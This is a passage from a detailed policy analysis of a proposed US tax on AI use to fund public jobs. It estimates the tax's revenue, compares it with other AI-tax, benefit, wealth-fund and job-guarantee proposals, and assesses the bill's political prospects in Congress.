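Even with $1 trillion of AI revenue, the program could hire only about one in 11 of the extra unemployed if unemployment reached 10 percent, and about one in 17 if it reached 20 percent. With $100 billion, it could hire fewer than one in 100 in either case.

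A steeper formula would fund more jobs, but not nearly enough. If the revenue rate rose by a full percentage point for each extra point of unemployment, it would reach 18 percent at 20 percent unemployment. At that rate, the tax on $1 trillion of AI revenue would fund 2.25 million jobs, or one for every 11 extra unemployed people.

In his op-ed, Casar wanted the government to replace every lost job. Even with $1 trillion of AI revenue, that would require a tax rate of 68 percent at 10 percent unemployment and 204 percent at 20 percent unemployment. Few customers would keep buying AI if it were taxed at 68 percent, and no company could pay a 204 percent tax.

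AI revenue is the assumption that matters most, because its low and high figures differ by a factor of ten, while the cost per job and the tax rate each vary by a factor of about four. Congress could control the cost per job most directly, by choosing cheaper work or lower pay.

The plan looks much better if AI causes only mild disruption. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports that Goldman Sachs researchers expect unemployment to rise by half a percentage point while displaced workers look for new jobs, though it could be higher for a time. Half a point is about 850,000 people. With $1 trillion of AI revenue, the tax could fund jobs for nearly half of them at its starting rate. A half-point rise from November's 4.0 percent would probably leave U-4 just below 5 percent, so the tax would stay at that rate.

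### Why revenue would not keep up with job losses

AI sales would probably grow if businesses used AI to replace workers, as Casar told DealBook, but each replacement would bring in little tax. If a business replaced an $80,000 worker with $20,000 of AI, the tax would be $600 at a 3 percent rate and $2,400 at 12 percent. Funding one $80,000 job would take about 133 such replacements at the lower rate and about 33 at the higher one.

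Raising the rate cannot solve this. Employers replace workers with AI mainly when the AI costs less, so their spending on it will usually be less than the cost of a similar public job. Even if the government took the entire $20,000, it would cover only a quarter of the cost of the job.

At a 12 percent rate, AI companies would need about $667,000 of revenue per displaced worker for the tax to fund an $80,000 job for each. At 3 percent, they would need nearly $2.7 million. The program would therefore depend on revenue from AI that does not replace anyone, such as software that helps a nurse write notes or a chemist search for a new drug.

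Falling AI prices would widen the gap. If the AI that replaced the worker cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, even a 12 percent tax would raise only $600. Total revenue could still grow if customers found enough new uses for cheaper AI. Cuban's tax would be less vulnerable to falling prices because it charges a fixed amount per token, so it would raise more money whenever people used more tokens. But as prices fell, the charge would become a larger share of the price, giving customers more reason to avoid it.

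### What if the job losses never come?

Serena Booth argues that the tax will raise little revenue if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. This answers the reasonable worry that Congress will create a large tax for a crisis that never happens.

Booth is right if the forecasts fail because AI disappoints and businesses stop buying it, but wrong if AI sells very well and employers use it to get more done with the same staff. In the second case, AI revenue could reach $1 trillion with unemployment at 5 percent or less, and the tax would raise $30 billion a year. That is about 7 percent of expected corporate tax revenue in 2026, according to figures in Bloomberg Government.

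The tax would raise less in a depression with a small AI industry. At 20 percent unemployment and $100 billion of AI revenue, it would bring in only $12 billion. This could happen in a severe recession that AI didn't cause, or if AI replaced many workers but was very cheap.

Although $30 billion is well under 1 percent of all federal revenue, as Booth could reply, it is a lot of money for a jobs program when most people who want work have it. The 375,000 jobs it could fund would attract many workers from private employers.

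Congress could make Booth's argument true by setting the tax at zero until U-4 passed 5 percent. AI companies and their customers would then pay nothing unless unemployment rose. But the jobs fund would be empty when a crisis began.

### What if the job losses come first?

Casar expects companies to lay people off before AI can do their work. If they do, the tax money could arrive too late. An insurer that dismisses 500 people now because it expects to install an AI system in two years would have no AI use to tax until then. A technology company might also cut staff to pay for chips and data centers, which the bill would not tax.

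The bill's schedule adds to the delay. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the tax would apply to sales from July 2028, and because it is an annual tax, the first payments might not arrive until 2029. Officials would then have to choose among grant applications before anyone could hire. Someone who lost a job in the summer of 2027 might wait two years for a place in the program, until less than a year before Amodei's original forecast ends in May 2030.

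The bill's dates for taxing and spending also don't match well. PolicyRisk reports that the jobs fund could pay for training from fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. But even if the bill had become law on the day Casar introduced it, the tax would have applied to less than two months of that fiscal year. Unless Congress provided other money, the fund would have had almost nothing to spend on training that year.

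Collecting the tax every quarter, as the government does with many other excises, would save several months. Congress could also give the program some ordinary budget money so that hiring could begin before the first tax payments arrived.

Meanwhile, the government would lose other revenue as people lost their jobs, because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali. If 1 percent of workers, earning average pay, lost their jobs, the government would lose about $18 billion of the $1.8 trillion it collects in payroll tax each year. That is six times what Casar's tax would raise from $100 billion of AI sales. The bill would also reserve all of the new money for the jobs program and related spending.

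### Saving in advance or borrowing

Congress could save the tax revenue while unemployment is low. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo has suggested a similar plan, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. His plan would add a 10 percent surcharge to token charges, and the government would hold the money in a "lockbox" for displaced workers.

How long a reserve could fund jobs also depends on AI revenue. If the industry had $1 trillion of taxable revenue a year, Casar's tax at 3 percent would raise $150 billion over five years, before interest. That could employ 1.7 million people for about 13 months. If taxable revenue were $100 billion a year, the money saved over five years would employ the same number of people for less than six weeks.

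A reserve would also require Congress not to use the money for extra spending. Federal trust funds normally hold their savings in Treasury bonds, so they lend the money to the rest of the government. If Congress spent that money on things it would not otherwise have approved, the government would have to borrow as much as if there were no reserve when the jobs program needed its savings back.

Unemployment insurance already combines saving with borrowing. States build up funds from employer taxes in good years and draw on them to pay benefits in bad ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, more than 30 states ran out of money in their funds and borrowed from the federal government. Employers in many of those states then paid higher federal unemployment taxes until the states repaid their loans. Congress could let the Work Protection Administration borrow in a similar way and repay the Treasury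 from later AI taxes.

Borrowing would get people into work much faster, but the debt could last far longer than the jobs. Employing 1.7 million people for two years would cost $272 billion. If the government borrowed that at 4 percent interest, a tax that raised $30 billion a year would take nearly 12 years to repay it, with nothing left over for new jobs. A tax that raised $3 billion a year would not cover the interest, which would start at about $11 billion a year.

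Borrowing against the AI tax makes sense only if the job losses are temporary or AI revenue later becomes very large. If millions of people needed public jobs permanently, Congress would have to find another source of money. Gordon and Patel, writing about the national debt, warn of a "fiscal illusion" in which lawmakers think a narrow AI tax has solved a problem that only broader taxes on capital income can fix. The warning applies equally to a promise to replace every job that AI eliminates.

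## How does the plan compare with other answers to AI job loss?

Casar's plan is unusual in combining a tax on AI use with public jobs. Dario Amodei, Bill Gates and Gabriel Weinberg would also tax AI use, but they mostly don't specify how to spend the revenue. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts wants a public job for anyone who asks, with no special tax on AI. Others would tax data centers or take shares in AI companies, and spend the money on benefits instead of jobs.

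| Plan | What it taxes | When help starts | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI tokens or revenue | When officials award grants; tax rates rise once U-4 passes 5% | Public jobs and some training |
| Amodei | AI revenue, at about 3% | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gates | Tokens and robots | Not specified | Some jobs reserved for people |
| Weinberg | Token charges, at 10% | When Congress decides | Support for displaced workers |
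| Warren | Energy that data centers use | Not specified | "Investment in people" |
| Wyden | Data centers | After a layoff; benefits last longer at 8.5% unemployment | Unemployment benefits and pay during retraining |
| Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | Every year, whatever the unemployment rate | Direct payments and public services |
| Pressley | Nothing specific to AI | When an adult wants a job | A public job at $25 an hour or more |

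### Other taxes on AI use

Amodei, Casar's main source on job losses, suggested a similar tax a year before the op-ed, in the same May 2025 interview in which he forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. It was a tax on revenue, although Axios called it a "token tax." Whenever a company made money from someone's use of a model, about 3 percent would go to the government, to be "redistributed in some way." Amodei said the tax was against his own economic interest. Unlike Casar, he did not link the rate to unemployment or say who should get the money.

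Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. At a 3 percent rate, raising $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, which is more than the US economy now produces annually. Raising $1 trillion over ten years would still take an average of $3.3 trillion of AI revenue a year.

Gates called for a tax on tokens and robots in an August 2026 essay. Casar had also cited Gates in the op-ed, so both business leaders Casar quoted on job losses have supported taxing AI use. Gates wants to discourage companies from replacing people, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). He also expects income tax revenue to fall if AI takes people's jobs.

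Gates criticizes payroll tax much as Casar does, and adds that employers can usually write off a robot immediately. But they can also deduct wages immediately, so the write-off matters less than he implies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes the tax, although he is "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if a tax made AI more expensive.

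A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot. Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" A warehouse with 50 mechanical arms controlled by one computer might have one robot or 50. Taxing the equipment's price would avoid the counting, but officials would still have to decide whether a machine such as a dishwasher counts as a robot.

Gates would also reserve some work for people by law, an idea he calls "Human Reserved." Some jobs would be protected permanently and others temporarily, for example to let factory workers near the end of their careers finish them, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He would still allow some AI in teaching and health care, where workers could use it to do more. Reserving jobs could protect a 60-year-old machinist much better than a 3 percent tax, because an employer could pay the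 tax and still replace him. But customers would pay more for the work, and a foreign factory could still automate it. Casar's rule that a person must do a job's main duties is a milder version, since it applies only to jobs that his program funds.

Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* differs from Casar's plan mainly on timing. It argues that Congress should begin collecting the money immediately and decide later how to spend it, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs or how quickly. The law would reserve the money for displaced workers. Waiting to decide would avoid committing Congress to construction jobs if most of the unemployed turned out to be accountants. But unemployed people could not count on any particular help, and a later Congress could change the law and spend the money on something else.

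Weinberg chose 10 percent to roughly match what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. Even if the rates match, the surcharge usually would not equal the payroll tax an employer saves by replacing a worker with AI. In the earlier example, where $20,000 of AI replaces an $80,000 worker, his surcharge would be $2,000, which is about a third of the payroll tax saved but more than three times the $600 due under Casar's tax.

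Mallory McMorrow also proposed a token tax in May, while running for the Senate in Michigan. She suggested "a modest fee" of a fraction of a cent per token on companies' AI use, according to The AI Daily Brief. Even a tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, or 200 times the price of a model that sells for $5 per million. Mark Cuban's suggested ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens is far lower, at a twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. Casar avoids this problem by taxing a percentage of the tokens' value.

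### Taxes on data centers

Senator Elizabeth Warren would start with an excise tax on the energy that AI data centers use. She wants larger data centers to pay more, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. In her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026), she presents the tax as part of a wider overhaul that would also raise taxes on wealthy people and corporations. FinanceBuzz reports that the money could strengthen unemployment insurance if AI causes major layoffs.

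Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At the rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed, its owner would owe about $8.8 million, whether the owner sold AI, gave it away or used it internally. An energy tax would also cover an open-weight model running in a large data center, without anyone having to prove that the model replaced workers.

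But electricity is an even worse measure of job losses than tokens are. If new chips did twice as much work with the same power, the tax on each task would fall by half. Like the tax on computing power in Casar's op-ed, an electricity tax would apply to training and to AI sold abroad, but not to AI that Americans buy from foreign data centers.

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, outlined his own data center tax on August 6, the same week Casar introduced his bill. Wyden's plan would impose an excise tax on data center operators and end several of their tax breaks, including some research credits and the immediate write-off for equipment. He wants to spend some of the money on displaced workers, according to Osmonbekov. In October he released draft legislation for both the tax and a larger safety net.

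Senator Mark Kelly's bill is closer to Casar's plan in how it would spend the money. It would tax large technology companies and put the revenue into an "AI Horizon Fund." Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say the fund would support job training, a stronger safety net and paid work that earns people a credential. A credential could help a former clerk move into an ordinary job later, which public jobs alone have mostly failed to do. The credential would be less useful if ordinary jobs had become permanently scarce.

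### Taking shares in AI companies

One of Senator Bernie Sanders's two proposals is a robot tax. According to the Tax Foundation, he recommended in a report on automation ending full deductions for equipment and adding an excise tax on technology that automates work.

Senator Bernie Sanders's other proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825, 2026), is much more radical. It would tax large AI companies in shares instead of money. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the government, which would then own half the company. An investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. If the company were worth $200 billion, the public would gain shares worth $100 billion. Under Casar's bill, the same company would owe $300 million a year if it had $10 billion of AI revenue.

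The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, advanced robots or AI chips, so Nvidia would seem to qualify. Osmonbekov describes the bill more narrowly, as a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company that later issued more shares would have to give the government a matching number.

The government's shares would go into a fund that could pay out up to 5 percent of its average value each year, minus costs. Congress would divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. If the fund were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent would be $50 billion, which is about $150 for every American or enough for 625,000 jobs at $80,000 each.

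However, the fund might not have that much cash. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends, which companies rarely pay when they are losing money. The fund could therefore hold very valuable shares and still pay people almost nothing. Casar sees the same problem with taxing AI companies' profits.

A share fund works best in the future that Amodei fears, where AI does most of the work and the owners of AI companies collect much of the country's income. The public would then own half of a very profitable industry, while Casar's tax would take only 3 percent of sales at first, however large the profits were. But a share fund would also give investors a strong reason to invest in something else or build the company abroad, because the government would take half of any AI company that grew past $200 million.

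A seven-member commission would also vote the government's shares and choose company directors, with workers' welfare among its official goals. Those directors could oppose layoffs at OpenAI, but not at an insurer that uses OpenAI's models to replace its clerks, and the public would even profit from the insurer's purchase.

Some AI companies like the general idea. Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and notes that Anthropic has suggested a sovereign wealth fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, according to Osmonbekov. They may still disagree sharply about how large that stake should be. The fund that Anthropic announced in October would hold 5 percent of the company's shares, a tenth of what Sanders wants.

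Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an "AI dividend," which would also give people cash. The model for such payments is Alaska, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Payments of that size could supplement a salary, but no one could live on them after losing a job.

### Longer benefits and wage insurance

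Wyden's draft, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), published by the Senate Finance Committee, would make the existing unemployment system more generous. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028. Florida, for example, now offers only 12 weeks when unemployment is low. Benefits could last 52 weeks if the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The national rate has been that high only twice since 1984, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. Casar's tax rates would start to rise much earlier, when U-4 passed 5 percent.

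Extending unemployment benefits would cost much less per person than creating public jobs. At $500 a week, an extra 26 weeks would cost $13,000 per person, so the $80,000 cost of one public job would cover six people. States could also start paying almost at once, because they already run the system and nobody would have to design projects, hire supervisors or choose among grant applications.

But unemployment insurance is based on past earnings, so it does little for graduates who cannot find a first job. Wyden would add a "jobseeker's allowance" for people it doesn't cover, such as gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If the allowance covered new graduates, it would reach the group for which the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

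Wyden also proposes "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support but also cites a Roll Call account of income support lasting up to two years. Officials would have to decide whether technology had caused each layoff, a judgment that ordinary unemployment benefits don't require.

Longer unemployment benefits only support people until they find another job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies too. Edwards (2026) suggests letting unemployed workers choose public employment instead of benefits, perhaps by expanding AmeriCorps, the national service program. She thinks health insurance is the greatest obstacle to helping people through long unemployment, since many Americans get theirs from an employer. Jobs under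 Casar's plan must include health coverage, which would solve this problem for the people who got one.

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If an accountant who earned $82,000 took a job at $50,000, a program that replaced half the difference would pay her $16,000 a year for a limited time. The Hill reports that Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a federal program of this kind. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), written for Brookings by the economist Litan, proposes a related form of protection.

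There is good evidence for wage insurance. The federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports offered it only to people aged 50 or over. Economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program paid for itself. With the insurance, workers could accept a lower-paid job instead of waiting for one that paid as much as their last.

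Wage insurance would suit many office workers better than a public construction job, as long as employers were hiring. It would not help someone who could not find any job, or a graduate with no earlier salary to insure.

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* puts training first, calling skills the most powerful defense against disruption. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend teaching workers about AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Some of the credit would pay for courses that companies would have bought anyway.

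### Other plans for public jobs

Pressley's resolution goes further than Casar's bill by calling for a legal right to a job. The federal government would pay for community-organized jobs for any adult who wanted one (Office of Representative Ayanna Pressley, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). Under Casar's bill, a person could get a job only if a nearby employer had won a grant and chose to hire them. Pressley's plan would therefore grow automatically in a crisis, while Casar's would be limited by the money in the fund.

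The guaranteed jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). If each job cost $80,000 a year, employing all 6.8 million people who were unemployed in November would cost $544 billion a year. Many employed people would want one of these jobs too, because the median American wage was $23.80 an hour in May 2024. Pressley wants this to push low-wage employers to raise pay to keep their workers. Some would raise pay and others would close. A resolution of this kind states a goal and would not create the program even if the House passed it.

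Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act is narrower than Casar's plan. It would fund temporary jobs for the roughly 2 million long-term unemployed Americans, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). Private employers are least likely to hire these people, so the program would probably take fewer workers from other employers than Casar's would. Representative Ro Khanna of California also has a plan for public work, which he calls "Work for America."

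### Jobs or cash?

Casar calls a small basic income amid mass unemployment "dystopic." He fears that AI companies will take most of the income while everyone else gets a modest check and has nothing to do. Others on the left share this view. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues for "Universal Economic Dignity, Not Universal Basic Income."

There is some evidence that work provides more than pay. Participants in the Marienthal experiment, for example, gained social contact and a sense of being valued, which a cash payment would not replace.

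Advocates of cash reply that people know what they need better than officials do. One laid-off clerk might use the money to retrain as a nurse. Another might care for a parent with dementia, which is useful work that no grant pays for. A third may be too ill to do either. The Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income, emphasizes that help should come quickly, match the scale of the disruption, and respect workers' autonomy. Someone with a dependable income can also refuse a dangerous or badly paid job.

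The government can send cash quickly. In 2020, Congress approved pandemic payments in late March, and the first ones reached bank accounts in mid-April. Casar's tax, by contrast, would not begin until a year after his bill became law.

The best case for cash is that it reaches everyone who needs it. Suppose unemployment reached 20 percent and the tax raised $120 billion from $1 trillion of AI revenue, as in the earlier benchmark. That money could give each of the 25.5 million extra unemployed people about $390 a month, which is too little to live on. A jobs program could employ only one in 17 of them, and the other 24 million would get nothing from the tax.

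A universal basic income is much harder to afford because it also goes to people with jobs. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. At its starting rate, Casar's tax would raise enough from $1 trillion of AI revenue to pay each adult about $9 a month. Casar is right that an AI tax of this size could fund only a tiny basic income, but that argument is weaker against cash payments limited to people without work.

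Cash may also lead some people to work less. In a large American trial, partly funded by Altman, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payments felt less stress in the first year, but the improvement did not last. They also worked about 1.3 hours less a week on average than the others. Fewer hours mean less output when employers are short of workers, but in a depression, a person who stops looking for work may leave an opening for someone else.

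Neither the trial nor Marienthal shows what would happen if millions of people lost their jobs at once. But the revenue figures make it hard to justify spending nearly all the money on jobs. A better plan would first give basic support to everyone who loses work, then offer public jobs to those still unemployed after several months. Letting people choose, as Edwards proposes, would also show how many prefer a job to a check.

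### Will new jobs appear anyway?

Some critics think the country needs none of these programs because new kinds of work will replace the old. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more useful, and that it is too soon to bet on either outcome. The foundation wants tax policy to stay flexible.

Historical evidence strongly supports this view. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Nobody planning a jobs program in 1940 would have trained people to write software or install solar panels. If Congress had taxed computers heavily to protect typists, some of that new work might have come later or gone to another country.

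But Weinberg points out that even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, the new jobs may come later and go to different people. A 55-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio gains little from an opening for a robot technician in Texas. Third Way also expects disruption rather than permanent job loss, yet it still wants better benefits and wage insurance. The historical record is therefore a better argument against a permanent jobs program than against temporary help.

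AI may also break the pattern, as Amodei fears, if it learns new tasks as quickly as people do. Economic growth could then create plenty of work without creating many jobs, because AI would do much of that work.

Congress does not have to decide now which side is right. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026), Choi and Connell extend a standard economic model of automation and find that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile" because it commits the government to one view of how AI will affect workers. Wyden's benefits adapt fairly well, since they cost little when few people are unemployed and expand when many are. Casar's tax adapts only partly. Its rates rise with unemployment but never fall below 2 and 3 percent, even if AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

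## Who supports the bill, and can it pass?

Two large public-sector unions and several progressive groups support Casar's bill, but only three other members of Congress had signed on by late August. The bill has almost no chance of passing before it lapses at the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so the House could pass a new version. But President Trump could veto it, and an AI tax does not appear to be among Democratic leaders' early priorities.

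### Where the bill stands

The U.S. House referred the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Casar sits only on the first, so he could help shape the jobs program but would need other members to take up the tax. Neither committee appears to have held a hearing, which is normal for a bill from the minority party; Republicans control both committees until January.

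Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs sponsored the bill with Casar from the start. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, joined them on August 20, according to PolicyRisk's page on the House bill. No Republican had signed on by then.

The bill does not appear to have a Senate companion, a matching bill that lets both chambers work on a proposal at once. The senators in Osmonbekov's September survey of related bills had their own plans. Casar does not need a companion yet because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. But he will eventually need the support of senators such as Ron Wyden and Mark Kelly, who have reason to prefer their own versions.

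Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends. The next Congress takes office on January 3, according to NBC10 Boston's *With Democrats retaking House and Senate, Mass. lawmakers eye leadership roles*. Casar would then have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and his cosponsors would have to sign on again. Reintroducing it would take little effort, and he could fix some of the bill's gaps in the new version, such as the apparent lack of a rule against cities using grants to replace their own spending.

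### Unions, advocates and the Progressive Caucus

The largest supporters are the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME). Casar's office also lists two progressive advocacy groups, Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action. AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, joined Casar and Gene Sperling on the call announcing the bill.

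Both unions could benefit from the jobs program because many of their members work for the schools and local governments that could win grants. They also know whether a school district could make good use of 40 more aides. But their support is weak evidence that private-sector office workers, who may have the most to fear from AI, want these jobs.

The unions have not settled on Casar's approach either. Weingarten also supports Kelly's bill, which emphasizes training and a stronger safety net, and so does Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. Casar's office does not list the Teamsters among his bill's supporters.

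The Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, does not appear to have endorsed the bill. The press release from Casar's office does not list the caucus as a supporter, although Foushee mentions in it that she is a member. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) counted the tax among "progressives' AI proposals" that Casar was promoting, but that is a reporter's description and does not show that the caucus voted to back the bill.

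The caucus does support the general idea of public jobs. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) describes a resolution that opposes rescuing AI companies if their share prices collapse and calls for federal spending to create jobs. Casar and Maxine Waters introduced it in October with 11 other Democrats, compared with the three who introduced the tax bill. The resolution is easier to sign because it doesn't include a tax.

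The tax might not raise enough for the jobs fund in a recession caused by an AI crash, because AI companies' revenue could fall just as unemployment rose. The resolution calls for spending to start immediately in a downturn, so Congress would probably have to borrow.

### Republicans, ALEC and the AI companies

Republican leaders and the White House do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. It has four sponsors and has not had a hearing, so they have had little reason to attack it.

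Republican senators disagree about taxing AI. In June, before Casar introduced the bill, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that a tax would slow American AI development and send it elsewhere, perhaps to China. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad," but he was speaking about AI taxes in general and did not commit to any bill.

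Casar has looked for Republican allies mainly on other issues. He told Semafor that progressives could work with right-wing civil libertarians to limit government surveillance and purchases of personal data. An alliance on privacy might not help the jobs bill, because conservatives who distrust government surveillance may also dislike a new tax and a new federal agency.

The clearest organized opposition to this kind of tax comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together mostly conservative state legislators and businesses to write model laws for states. Its model law, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, would ban state taxes that apply to AI but not to similar software, as well as special taxes on the computing power AI uses. It also urges Congress to prohibit federal taxes of the same kind.

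Casar's tax would fit ALEC's definition of a discriminatory tax. If one company sold ordinary software that fills in standard contracts and another sold an AI model that drafts them, only the second would owe the tax, even if a law firm used both products for the same work. ALEC considers this unfair and a drag on innovation. Casar is more concerned with how the tax system treats the AI compared with a paralegal, whose wages are subject to payroll tax. A system that treats both kinds of software equally can still favor them over people.

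States that adopt the model law could not block a federal AI tax, because federal law overrides state law. Even a federal ban on AI taxes would give AI companies limited protection, since a later Congress could repeal it in the same bill that created the tax. The model law matters more for state proposals, such as Tom Steyer's in California.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Osmonbekov's questions about the bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued for higher taxes. In January he warned billionaires that if they did not support a good tax policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." He has not said whether he thinks Casar's bill is good policy.

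Sam Altman gave Congress a reason to wait when he said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said the progressive tax plans make sense if AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web, but nobody knows yet whether it will be.

### What the polls asked

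There appears to be no public poll on taxing AI use to pay for public jobs, as Casar proposes. The closest is the June 2026 survey of working-class voters that Justice Research Group conducted for Working Families Power, in which 69 percent supported a tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI.

In the same survey, more voters supported training than supported that tax. According to Common Dreams, 85 percent supported large-scale retraining and apprenticeships for workers whose jobs AI changes. Seventy-three percent worried that AI would cause job losses, and 62 percent feared that those losses would affect them or people close to them. The stronger support for training is awkward for Casar, who wants at most a fifth of the money to go to it. But people usually like a benefit more than a tax, and the question about training did not mention who would pay.

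Casar told the cable news channel MS NOW that more than 75 percent of Americans want sensible AI rules to prevent mass unemployment, mass surveillance or national security risks. The polls that Common Dreams cites support only part of this claim. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a March 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, 76 percent were concerned about AI enabling unprecedented government surveillance. People who hold both views could still oppose a tax on AI.

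Public jobs have had some support in older polls. In 2018 the polling firm Civis Analytics asked about guaranteeing every adult a job, paid for by a 5 percent income tax increase on people earning more than $200,000. About 52 percent were in favor and 29 percent against. The question was a fairer test than many because it included a tax, but few respondents would have expected to pay it. A useful poll on Casar's bill would cover both the jobs and the possibility of higher AI prices.

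### AI money in the elections

On the day he introduced the bill, Casar urged Democrats to reject campaign support from the AI industry. His main target was Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but they cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

The super PAC Leading the Future entered 2026 with $70 million, according to AI Money Watch figures cited by Common Dreams. By August it had spent more than $1 million each on four Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Ritchie Torres in New York. Jackson lost his primary, while Bean beat a progressive in hers. The fifth-largest amount, more than $960,000, went to help James Kingston, a Georgia Republican. AI Money Watch is run by Demand Progress, whose sister organization endorsed Casar's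 bill, but anyone can check the figures because super PACs must report their spending.

Casar predicted that support from Leading the Future would become "as toxic" as support from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, whose super PAC has spent heavily in Democratic primaries. His pledge would work mainly by making the group's support embarrassing, because a candidate can disown the group and refuse donations from its backers but cannot stop it from buying advertisements.

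The industry is also divided. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a tax much like Casar's, but a Democrat who took Casar's advice literally would turn down that group's help too.

The money does not show how anyone would vote on an AI tax, and most of these candidates might have opposed one anyway. Four friendly Democrats could not defeat a bill in a House where the party will have at least 258 seats. The spending could matter more by making party leaders reluctant to hold a vote that would bring millions of dollars in ads against members in close districts.

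### The next Congress

By November 22, Democrats had won 258 of the 435 House seats, with four races undecided, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Those majorities are enough to pass a tax but not to override a veto.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 258 |
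| Pass the Senate as a budget bill | 51 | 56 |
| End debate on an ordinary Senate bill | 60 | 56 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 258 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 |

Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending. The AI tax would probably qualify. Some of the program's rules, such as the requirement that a person do each job's main duties, might not qualify, because the Senate can strike provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget.

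Richard Neal of Massachusetts expects to chair the Ways and Means Committee, where he would have great influence over whether the tax gets a hearing. It would be his second time as chair (Bramwell, 2026, *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center*). After the election, he said he wanted to extend health insurance tax credits and repair trade with Canada and Mexico (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, 2026, *Neal Discusses Priorities For Next Congressional Term*). The station's short report includes nothing about AI.

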